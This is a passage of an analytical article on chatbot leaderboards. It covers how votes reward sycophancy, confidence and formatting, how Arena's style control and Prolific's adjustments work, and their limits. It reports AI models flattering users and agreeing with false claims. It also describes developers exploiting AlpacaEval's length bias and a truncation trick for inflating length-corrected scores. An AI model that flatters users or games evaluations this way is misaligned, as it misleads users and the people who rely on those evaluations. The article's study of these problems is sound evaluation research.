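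Participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one, by about 0.8 points out of five for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic. On one test it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one.

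When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right one 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Participants didn't see this test, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. The experiment also can't show whether they disliked the disagreement itself or a cooler tone that came with it, because the instructions changed both.

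A June 2026 experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found a similar pattern. People talked to a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or gave a balanced view. They trusted the balanced one most (5.49) and the agreeing one nearly as much (5.17), with the opposing one well behind (4.56). One participant found the opposing chatbot unreliable because it adopted their opinion after a single challenge. So a chatbot can lose trust by giving in, at least when the user notices.

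If leaderboard voters behave like this, a company that made its model more candid than its rivals would lose votes, while one that made an agreeable model even more agreeable would gain little. That would discourage developers from fixing sycophancy without pushing them to add more. HUMAINE's single odds ratio can't settle this, because it is calculated as if each extra unit of flattery had the same effect. The experiments also differ from a leaderboard. Naveed and Fain's participants each saw only one version, and a model that satisfies people on its own might lose to a more flattering one shown beside it.

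### Confidence and the mistakes voters miss

Arena's data give a result comparable to HUMAINE's for calibration. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge which of two Arena answers showed more of a given trait, then compared those judgments with the votes. Each trait's score works out to the share of all battles that the answer with more of the trait won, minus the share it lost. More confident answers scored +0.10 and more factually correct ones +0.11. Answers that admitted more uncertainty or limitations scored −0.05.

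Voters thus rewarded sounding sure about as much as being right. Some of this is reasonable, because confidence is justified when a model has good grounds for its answer. The scores also don't adjust for model strength, and they rely on a language model's judgment of correctness rather than a fact-check. HUMAINE's estimate is more informative because it covers confidence that the evidence doesn't justify and adjusts for each model's strength.

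Hedging can lower users' approval of a model even when it helps them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues tested this with answers to search questions. When the model hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but"), people's own answers became more accurate, but they had less confidence in the model's answer and were less willing to act on it. A warning should have that effect, but a developer who looked only at approval would remove the hedging.

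Voters also struggle to judge reliability when asked about it directly. In HUMAINE's first large round, participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that everyday conversations rarely reveal these qualities. They also cite 2024 research by Hosking and colleagues, which found that human raters under-report factual errors and favour assertive answers.

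The harshest criticism of Arena's voters comes from Surge AI, which reviewed 500 of their votes and disagreed with 52%. In one example, voters chose an answer with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The losing answer had pointed out the difference. In another, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge blames voters who skim for two seconds and reward confidence, length, formatting and emoji.

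The two examples are convincing as examples, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge didn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how it treated ties. If every vote was a choice between two answers, random votes would have disagreed with Surge about half the time. Taken literally, the audit implies that Arena's votes contain no information about quality. That conflicts with Chiang and colleagues' finding that the crowd agreed well with experts, and with a ranking that puts 2026 models hundreds of places above those of 2023. Surge may have picked unusually close or bad cases. Its claim about emoji also conflicts with LMArena's estimate, and it published no measurement of how long voters spend reading.

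Surge and Prolific both sell human evaluation, so both benefit if AI developers conclude that free votes from anonymous visitors aren't good enough. Surge argues this directly in its audit. Prolific's finding that its participants mostly reward substance is also good advertising for them. Prolific published its odds ratios in enough detail for others to question them, but it doesn't release the conversations because it fears developers would train on them, so outsiders can't check whether the answers it scored as sycophantic were actually sycophantic.

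## What does style control do, and does it make rankings more accurate?

Leaderboard operators know that presentation affects votes, and several now correct for it. Arena's correction, style control, estimates how models would rank if all their answers had the same length and formatting. It can move a model by dozens of places. Nobody has shown that the new order is more accurate, partly because it isn't obvious what "accurate" should mean for a ranking of what people like.

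### From the ordinary regression to the adjusted one

Arena calculates its ratings with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome. In the version LMSYS described, each battle is a row in a table with a column for each model. The row has +1 for the model shown on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost.

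Style control adds a column to this table for each style feature. With LMSYS's four features (length, headers, lists and bold phrases), the equation becomes:

$$\ln(\text{odds that A beats B}) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

Here *β* is a model's strength, while *z* and *γ* are, as before, the difference in a feature and its coefficient.

For every feature, including length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total. Many answers lack features such as bold text, and when one answer has none, the result is 1 whether the other has one bold phrase or forty. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference, so forty phrases count for far more than one. In their larger model, they also capped the most extreme 1% of differences at each end so that a few unusual battles wouldn't dominate the estimates.

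The adjusted rating is *β*, converted to the usual 400-point scale. It predicts the result of a battle in which every *z* is zero, meaning the two answers have equal amounts of each feature. Style control keeps every vote, but it treats a win with the longer answer as weaker evidence of a model's strength and a win with the shorter answer as stronger evidence.

### An example with two models

Suppose models A and B are compared 1,000 times, and length is the only style feature. For simplicity, let *z* be +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

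| Longer answer | Battles | Wins for A | Odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 800 | 640 | 4 to 1 |
| B's | 200 | 100 | 1 to 1 |
| All battles | 1,000 | 740 | 2.85 to 1 |

The ordinary regression uses only the bottom row. A wins 74% of the votes, which puts it 182 rating points ahead.

The adjusted regression fits the top two rows separately. It fits both exactly if A's strength doubles A's odds and length doubles the odds of the longer answer. A's odds are then 4 to 1 (2 × 2) when its answer is longer and 1 to 1 (2 ÷ 2) when B's is longer. With equal lengths, A's odds would be 2 to 1, which gives it an adjusted lead of 120 points. The other 62 points came from A writing the longer answer more often.

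This calculation works only because B sometimes wrote more than A. If A's answer had always been longer, the votes would have been consistent with any split of the credit between strength and length. A real leaderboard avoids this problem by estimating one length coefficient from all models' battles and applying it to every model. That assumes length helps each model equally, which may be wrong if one model's extra words add explanation and another's are padding.

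### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

LMSYS adapted style control from a correction for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as its judge instead of human voters. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won.

It was easy to raise that score by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested one model with different instructions. It scored 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. They wanted to know what a model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the baseline's, so they fitted a regression of this form:

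$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh(d) + \text{difficulty}\big)$$

The logistic function converts any number into a probability, *d* is the difference in length measured in standard deviations, and *φ* is a length coefficient that the researchers estimated separately for each model. The tanh function flattens out at large values, so an enormous difference in length has little more effect than a big one. The last term accounts for some requests being harder than others for the baseline. To get the corrected score, the researchers set *d* to zero.

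After the correction, the same model scored 41.9% with the concise instruction and 51.6% with the detailed one. Company-owned models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose, with Claude 3 Opus going from 29.0% to 40.4%. The biggest falls were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Arena, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

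That last result doesn't show that style control makes Arena's rankings more accurate. Arena had no style control at the time, so Dubois and colleagues made an AI judge agree more closely with human votes that weren't corrected for style. The improvement suggests that length influenced the judge more than it influenced people, but it can't show that people care about length too much.

They also showed a way to cheat a length-corrected leaderboard. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The resulting set won 3.7% of comparisons, but the simplest version of the correction raised its score to 25.9% because it treated the losses as a result of brevity. Limiting the size of the length coefficient lowered the score to 12.2%. Arena is probably less exposed to this trick, since a single model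 has little effect on a coefficient that all the models share.

### Which models moved on Arena?

LMSYS published its first adjusted ranking in August 2024. Five models had shared sixth place in the raw ranking, and the adjustment spread them between fourth and eighteenth. The table shows their ranks, along with Claude 3 Opus's, under three versions of the adjustment.

| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
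|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus, controlling for formatting alone made more difference than controlling for length alone, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. There are two likely reasons. A model's rating changes by roughly the coefficient multiplied by how far the model's style differs from its opponents', so a small coefficient can matter a lot for a model with an unusual style. The formatting coefficients also grow when the regression leaves out length.

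On a separate board for difficult prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from 4th to 11th. A version of GPT-4o stayed 1st on both boards.

The adjusted ranking agreed better with people's everyday experience of GPT-4o-mini and Claude, which is mildly reassuring, though a correction can produce the expected ranking and still be wrong.

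Zilinskas and colleagues make the same point about a case with larger ranking changes. On compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model would find the adjusted list more believable, but that prior belief isn't based on the votes. The adjusted list also still had some surprising results. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, stayed fourth, while Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th.

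### Arena's default view

Style control began as an additional view of the leaderboard, and by August 2025 it was apparently the default for chat. The evidence is indirect. In its *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for 26 August 2025, Arena explained that style affects votes differently when chatbots search the web, so it would be "defaulting this leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry" while it studied the difference. This exception would make little sense unless the other chat leaderboards already used style control.

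The changelog has no entry for the switch. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged every change of method since July 2025, so the switch probably happened before then. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark scores, still labelled the adjusted text ranking as the default view in late October 2026.

The default correction appears to cover the same kinds of features as in 2024. When LMArena released 140,000 conversations in 2025 with *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, it listed counts of tokens and formatting marks as the data it used for style control. It also found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable between April and July of that year. LMArena tested adding tone and emoji in April 2025, but the changelog doesn't mention adding either to the default correction.

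Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, user-uploaded images, web search and documents. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public code behind the boards, can produce both versions. Compar:IA also shows the adjusted ranking by default, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a correction for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

### Does the adjustment remove bias or quality?

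In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to its regression, and neither is controversial. Arena had started turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Neither advantage depends on the quality of the new answer, so removing both should make the ranking fairer.

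Length and formatting are different because the model determines them, and they in turn affect how people vote. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator. LMSYS described style features as possible confounders, which are normally outside causes that influence both of the things being compared. Dubois and colleagues more precisely called length an "undesirable mediator", though whether it is undesirable is the question at issue.

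Adjusting for a mediator removes the part of an effect that works through it. For example, exercise prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. If researchers compare active and inactive people who have the same blood pressure, they learn only how much exercise helps in other ways. Their estimate is too low as a measure of the total benefit of exercise.

A raw rating estimates how much people like a model's answers as written, while an adjusted rating estimates how much they would like them if length and formatting were equal across models. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers might reasonably want the raw rating, since customers will see the answers in that form. A company that plans to give the chatbot strict instructions about length and formatting may learn more from the adjusted one.

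Adjusting for style makes sense if style sways voters independently of content. In that case, the 62 points that model A lost in the example were a reward for writing more, and the adjusted ranking is a better guide to substance. The objection is that good answers also tend to be longer and better organised. If A's longer answers won because they included a step that B left out, style control penalised A for being thorough.

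Critics of style control are right that it can discount quality as well as style. This happens when a model's better answers are also its longer or more organised ones, because the style coefficient then includes some of the value of a better answer. It also happens when formatting helps people read, since formatting is then part of the answer's quality. But it doesn't happen just because better models use more formatting. The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, so a model that is better across the board can still get credit for that while losing credit for its bold text.

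There is some evidence that formatting can help people learn. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Schneider and others that combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants. In teaching materials, headings, emphasis and other signals of what matters helped people remember more and apply it better. People also reported less mental effort. But they were trying to learn rather than choose between two answers, so the same formatting may still mislead leaderboard voters.

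Zilinskas and colleagues ran three checks on compar:IA's votes, and none of them settles the dispute:

- A model's average use of bold, lists and headers had a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating and 0.46 with its adjusted one. Good models may format more, or formatting may be what earned them their votes.
- Bold text had a stronger link with winning among low-rated models (20.3% higher odds per standard deviation) than among high-rated ones (13.5%). This could mean that formatting makes up for weak content, but the researchers had used the votes themselves to decide which models were low-rated.
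- The more formatting a model used, the more rating points it lost, with a correlation of −0.98. That confirms that the correction does what its designers intended, whether or not it should.

Whether or not style control makes rankings more accurate, it gives developers who tune their models to climb a leaderboard less reason to pad answers. AlpacaEval's correction cut the gain from telling a model to "be detailed" rather than "be concise" from 41 percentage points to about 10. But the correction can't distinguish padding from useful explanation, so it reduces the reward for both.

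### The comparison with outside benchmarks

One way to test a correction is to see whether it brings a leaderboard closer to tests of ability that don't rely on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues used the same battles to calculate a raw ranking of compar:IA's models, one adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for every feature they had measured.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

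The researchers then compared each ranking with seven benchmarks, using only models that they could match to the same version in both the ranking and the benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
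| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven correlations. Adjusting for every feature lowered six of them, most of them by a larger amount. The correlations should have risen if style control uncovered ability that formatting had hidden.

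The differences are too uncertain to prove that the formatting adjustment does harm. Every 95% interval for the change included zero, although FrontierMath's ran from −0.223 to exactly zero. On the broad index, the interval ran from a 0.079 decrease in the correlation to a 0.054 increase. Seven results were in the same direction, but the benchmarks share many of the same models, so these are far from seven independent tests.

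The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which the researchers couldn't match to the broad index, so it can't show whether their huge moves on the public leaderboard made the ranking more accurate. Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, science or code. A ranking could therefore get better at identifying which models write the clearest advice about a quarrel with a neighbour without agreeing more closely with FrontierMath scores.

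By contrast, adjusting compar:IA for formatting raised its correlation with four versions of Arena's text ranking by 0.008 to 0.072, though again every interval included zero. Arena also records preferences, so a closer match with it would show that two groups of voters agree, but both groups could have the same weaknesses.

The fairest reading is that style control clearly changes what a leaderboard measures, but there is no good evidence that the leaderboard then measures ability better. The test counts against a strong version of the bias theory, in which formatting badly distorts the raw ranking and controlling for it makes the ranking accurate. Correcting a distortion that large should have produced a visible improvement on at least some of the benchmarks.

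### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues advise leaderboards to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. If a model ranks about the same on both, its position doesn't depend much on presentation. The position of a model that drops from second to 28th is more doubtful, and a buyer would do well to read some of its answers before trusting either ranking.

They also want operators to say what the correction removes and to present it as a choice. When LMArena announced its new website in May 2025, it said style control shows people's preferences when style and formatting are "filtered". That makes it sound as though the correction removes only decoration, but it may also remove some completeness and clarity.

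Showing voters the same answer with formatting randomly added or removed would settle whether style control makes rankings more accurate, but researchers have yet to run this experiment. Operators could then compare the effect on votes with the coefficient they use for style control. On compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text is associated with 11% higher odds of winning, after controlling for the other features. If adding that much bold at random also raised the odds by 11%, the coefficient would be correct, and the adjustment would remove only the effect of presentation. If it made no difference, the whole 11% would have come from better answers that happened to contain more bold, and style control would be wrongly lowering the scores of the models that wrote them.

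Even a clear effect wouldn't show that voters are wrong to like bold text. To test that, the experiment would need a second measure besides the vote, such as a short question about what the answer said. If people chose the formatted version but understood it no better, their preference would look much more like a bias.

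## Why can style control not remove the advantage of an agreeable answer?

Style control adjusts only for the features an operator puts into the regression, and on Arena those appear to be length and formatting. It indirectly removes some of the reward for a pleasant manner, because cheerful answers also tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. But by LMArena's estimates, more than half of the small advantage of a very positive tone stays in the rating.

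An operator could add flattery to the regression as one more feature. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, in which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain style control, allows features "as simple or complicated as you want", including ones that a language model extracts. There are five reasons to doubt that this would work, the most serious being that flattery is hard to measure. The statistical objection is weaker than it looks.

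### Flattery can't be counted

A program can count the words in an answer without using the question, but to detect whether "you're on track" is flattery, it needs information about what the user claimed and whether the claim was true. LMArena's tone labels couldn't identify flattery this way because they didn't take the user's messages into account. Liu's analysis of Arena battles included a sycophancy score based on simple text features, and the score didn't predict wins (*p* = 0.72). Liu concluded that flattery doesn't win on Arena, but the score may not have captured flattery.

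Researchers at Meta, whose models compete on Arena, have built a better measure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a language model labels each claim the user makes, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the chatbot's response on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It flags a response for inappropriate agreement only if the response fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In one test, the model matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 items.

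The researchers applied it to 12,759 Arena votes in which the user had made a claim. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer won, minus how often it lost.

| User's claim | Net preference for agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 |
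| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 |

Arena's voters favoured agreement whether it was right or wrong. A correction for all agreement would therefore treat a model that confirms a true claim the same as one that endorses a bad excuse.

Across Arena and two other datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Arena fits this conclusion less well than the other two, because its largest listed figure is for invalid moral claims. But that figure may rest on little more than 100 votes, which would give it a margin of error of around 13 points. None of the figures adjusts for model strength. Winning answers were only slightly more likely than losing ones to be flagged for inappropriate agreement.

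Even random scoring errors would weaken a correction. If half of the variation in measured flattery between a model's answers is error, the regression would estimate a coefficient about half its true size, and the correction would remove only about half of the advantage. A model that had gained 20 points from flattery would keep about 10 of them. The Meta grader's accuracy suggests that better measurement is possible, which would reduce this problem.

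### A model that always flatters

Suppose flattery could be measured perfectly, but each model flatters by the same amount in every answer. Write *s*<sub>A</sub> for model A's level of flattery. With flattery added, the regression becomes:

$$\ln(\text{odds that A beats B}) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

The terms can be regrouped by model:

$$= (\beta_A + \gamma s_A) - (\beta_B + \gamma s_B)$$

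The votes reveal only the difference between the two brackets, and they can't show how much of each bracket is strength and how much is flattery. To see this, pick any number *c*, add *c* × *s* to each model's strength, and subtract *c* from the flattery coefficient:

$$(\beta_A + c\,s_A) - (\beta_B + c\,s_B) + (\gamma - c)(s_A - s_B) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

The predictions are identical for every value of *c*, so collecting more votes won't help estimate it. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, gives this as a simple example of an effect that can't be identified. Yan is interested in home advantage in sport, which statisticians can estimate because teams play both home and away. If one team played every match at home and the other never did, nobody could separate the effect of playing at home from the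 difference in skill.

Now take two equally good models, Plain and Flatterer, whose answers have the same length and formatting. Flatterer is one standard deviation more flattering in every battle, and flattery has the effect that Prolific estimated on HUMAINE, an odds ratio of 1.12. Flatterer wins about 53% of the votes. At least three explanations fit that result equally well:

| Explanation | Flatterer's lead in strength | Points from flattery |
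|---|---|---|
| Flatterer is better, and flattery does nothing | +20 | 0 |
| The models are equal, and flattery wins votes | 0 | +20 |
| Flatterer is worse, and flattery wins many votes | −20 | +40 |

The second row is true in this example. But a regression without a flattery term gives the first row, so Flatterer keeps a lead of about 20 points, with or without style control. Adding the term doesn't solve the problem, because both rows fit the votes equally well. Many statistical programs would still print an answer, because they break such ties in favour of small coefficients, but the split would then depend on that rule rather than on the votes.

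On a real leaderboard, though, models don't flatter by a constant amount. Suppose a third equally good model, Sometimes, flatters in half of its answers. Against Plain, it wins 53% of the votes when it flatters and 50% when it doesn't, so the operator can estimate the effect of flattery from the difference. Because style control uses one coefficient for all models, the operator can then subtract 20 points from Flatterer's score too, even though Flatterer never varies. Detecting such a small difference would take several thousand battles of each kind, and a board with 9.2 million votes has enough.

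*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, draws the same distinction. The effects of a competitor's fixed traits can be counted as part of its estimated strength, while the effects of factors that change from one comparison to the next are easier to separate from strength. Arena's recent corrections for position and for models from the same company rely on these changing factors, as does HUMAINE's within-model estimate for sycophancy.

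So the algebra rules out a correction only in an extreme case. A more realistic worry is that the operator estimates the shared coefficient from models whose flattery varies, then applies it to a model that flatters all the time. This assumes that constant agreeableness wins votes at the same rate as an occasional compliment. The correction would be too large if people tire of constant praise, and too small if they come to trust a chatbot that never contradicts them.

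### Removing warmth can remove help

If someone who has just lost their job asks a chatbot to look over their CV, an encouraging answer may be more useful than a cold one with the same edits, because they are more likely to act on it. Adjusting for warmth would then penalise a model for giving the more useful answer, just as adjusting for length can penalise a model for being thorough.

According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a model behaves correctly when it affirms a valid claim, respects a genuine preference or acknowledges what someone has been through. LMArena's experimental tone correction couldn't distinguish such responses from unwarranted agreement. It lowered the rank of xAI's Grok 3, known for its emotional appeal, and raised that of the more subdued Claude 3.7, but the tone labels didn't indicate whether Grok's enthusiasm was misplaced.

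A softer manner also doesn't always make the result worse. In a second experiment, Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Participants drafted each email alone, got feedback at least twice from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and revised. The accuracy-first version led people to expand their emails more than the mildly sycophantic version did. But a language model that graded the emails, and was not told which version had given feedback, found no significant difference in their final quality. If that result is right, sycophancy did no detectable harm on this task that a correction could undo. However, scoring two short emails from 0 to 5 may be too coarse a test to detect a difference, and the chatbots could only give feedback, not rewrite the text.

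This is a good argument against correcting for warmth but a poor one against correcting for agreement with false claims, because a chatbot can be kind to someone without telling them that their mistake is right. A correction based on the Meta grader's flag for inappropriate agreement would not adjust for kindness. It would also affect a limited share of battles, because many users don't claim anything. The 12,759 votes with a claim came from a sample of up to 50,000.

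### If every model becomes more flattering

Ratings depend only on differences between models. If every developer made its model one standard deviation more flattering, the regression's flattery term would stay the same:

$$\gamma\,\big[(s_A + 1) - (s_B + 1)\big] = \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

If every developer made its chatbots equally more flattering, neither the raw nor the adjusted ratings would change, but users would get more flattery. Prolific makes this argument about its own leaderboard. The first developer to add flattery might gain 20 points, then lose them as rivals copied it. After that, any company that returned to candid answers would lose 20 points, so the flattery could persist even though it no longer helped anyone's rank.

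In practice, models don't all change at once. If an older, less flattering model is still in battles, the newer ones will gain on it. The drift then shows up in the votes, but it looks the same as progress. Arena's policy makes the drift even harder to detect, because the company can retire a model from battles when a newer one in the same series appears and can show new and leading models more often.

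A leaderboard could miss a drift toward flattery shared by all models, which is easier to see on a fixed scale. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested different models with the same 60 opening messages, which covered 30 tasks, each written once with the user leaning one way and once with the user leaning the other. A language model rated the replies from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), and the ratings showed no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

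The argument also concerns detecting flattery rather than the incentive to add it. If a correction removed the reward for flattery, the first developer to add it would gain nothing, and the race wouldn't start. The possibility of shared drift is therefore a reason to measure flattery outside the leaderboard, but not to leave the leaderboard uncorrected.

### The votes themselves don't change

Style control changes the published ratings and leaves the votes as they were. Arena shares some conversations in public datasets and in private evaluations for model providers, and its research data include prompts and voting outcomes. A developer can use such data to train a reward model, which learns from human choices to score answers and then helps train a chatbot. Fang and colleagues give the standard form, in which *r* is the score of an answer:

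$$P(\text{answer 1 beats answer 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_2 - r_1}}$$

This formula has no term for style or for the strength of the model that wrote the answer. Anything that helps predict the vote, including flattery, can become part of *r*. Even if an operator removed all 20 points from the public ranking, the same preference would remain in the data.

Prolific warns that a developer who trained on its votes without separating the models would optimise for a flattery bonus of about 50 rating points, when the real bonus is about 20. But a reward model scores the whole answer, so it may reward accuracy directly instead of treating flattery as a sign of it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on paired answers, the models favoured the sycophantic version no more than people did. They differed from people much more on vague answers and jargon.

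Developers can also correct the data before training on it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took losing answers, rewrote them to exaggerate one fault, and added these versions to the training data as more losing answers. For vagueness, this cut the reward models' disagreement with human judges by 22.8 percentage points. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already been choosing sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. A leaderboard operator can't make developers apply such a correction or ensure they do it correctly.

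Correcting for some features may also shift developers' effort to the uncorrected ones. If extra length no longer raises a model's score, its developer has more reason to make it accurate, but also more reason to make it likeable. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that rewarding likeable qualities can also make a model agree when it shouldn't. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judge played those values down. The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

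### What happens when Prolific removes flattery?

The best reply to these doubts is that somebody has tried the correction and very little changed. Prolific rebuilt HUMAINE's ranking as an experimental "taste board", which estimates each model's strength after removing the effects of sycophancy, length and confidence that the evidence didn't justify. Across 51 models, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary one. The top ten looked like this:

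| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |

Prolific's explanation is that the models that rely on flattery were already near the bottom, so removing its effect barely reorders the top.

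A correlation of 0.99 leaves more room for movement than it seems to. The usual formula for a rank correlation is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the number of places each one moves. With 51 models, all of them could move by about two places and the correlation would still round to 0.99. The correlation is so high mainly because the best and worst models are too far apart for any plausible amount of flattery to make them swap. Gemini 2.5 Pro still fell from fifth to tenth, a drop that would matter to a company in fifth place. Prolific says to treat these shifts as a guide to direction, not as precise measurements.

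One reading of the result is that flattery has little effect on rank. The 20-point figure is for a difference of one standard deviation in flattery, and models' averages probably differ by less than that. A model that was a third of a standard deviation more flattering would gain about 7 points. Gains of that size would reorder closely ranked models without changing the rest of the ranking, which is roughly what happened.

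The other explanation is that the adjustment misses most of the flattery. If Prolific's sycophancy scores had been random numbers, removing their effect would have changed almost nothing, and the correlation would have been close to 1. A high correlation is therefore no evidence that the scores work. Better evidence is that they predict votes, so they must measure something. Prolific also reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which had some of the least sycophantic winning answers, rose furthest on the adjusted board. But the same scores produced both findings, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

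A language model can easily detect gushing praise but is less likely to detect flattery by omission, such as a friendly review of a retirement plan that never mentions inflation. Prolific also found that its measurements could predict the winner of a battle only about 66% of the time, and several attempts to improve on this failed. Chance or personal taste may explain the remaining third, but subtle agreement could also contribute.

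The first reading is probably right for the board as a whole, because an effect large enough to reorder the whole ranking should have shown up more clearly even in a rough measure. The question is still open near the top, where scores are very close. If a correction removed only half of a 20-point advantage, the remaining 10 points would be enough to change several ranks there.

### What would a better correction need?

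An operator could test a correction by entering the same model twice under different code names and instructing one copy to add praise without changing the substance of its answers. If praise wins votes, the flattering copy should score higher before the correction, and a correction that works should make the two copies' scores equal. An 80% chance of detecting a 20-point lead would require about 2,400 direct battles between the copies, fewer than Arena's leading text model had in November.

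Randomly adding praise to some answers would also give a more trustworthy coefficient, because the flattering answers would no longer differ from the others in unmeasured ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied this principle with paired answers, but on too small a scale.

Planted praise doesn't test whether a model agrees with falsehoods. An operator needs prompts with known answers for that, such as the test in which Naveed and Fain's simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Personal quarrels have no known answers, but an operator can compare what a model tells each side. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, including pairs that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever asks. In its tests of advice, the paper also uses the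 same judge to score replies written by people, so the chatbots can be compared with a normal level of validation. A correction could start from that human level instead of from zero, which helps with the worry about penalising warmth.

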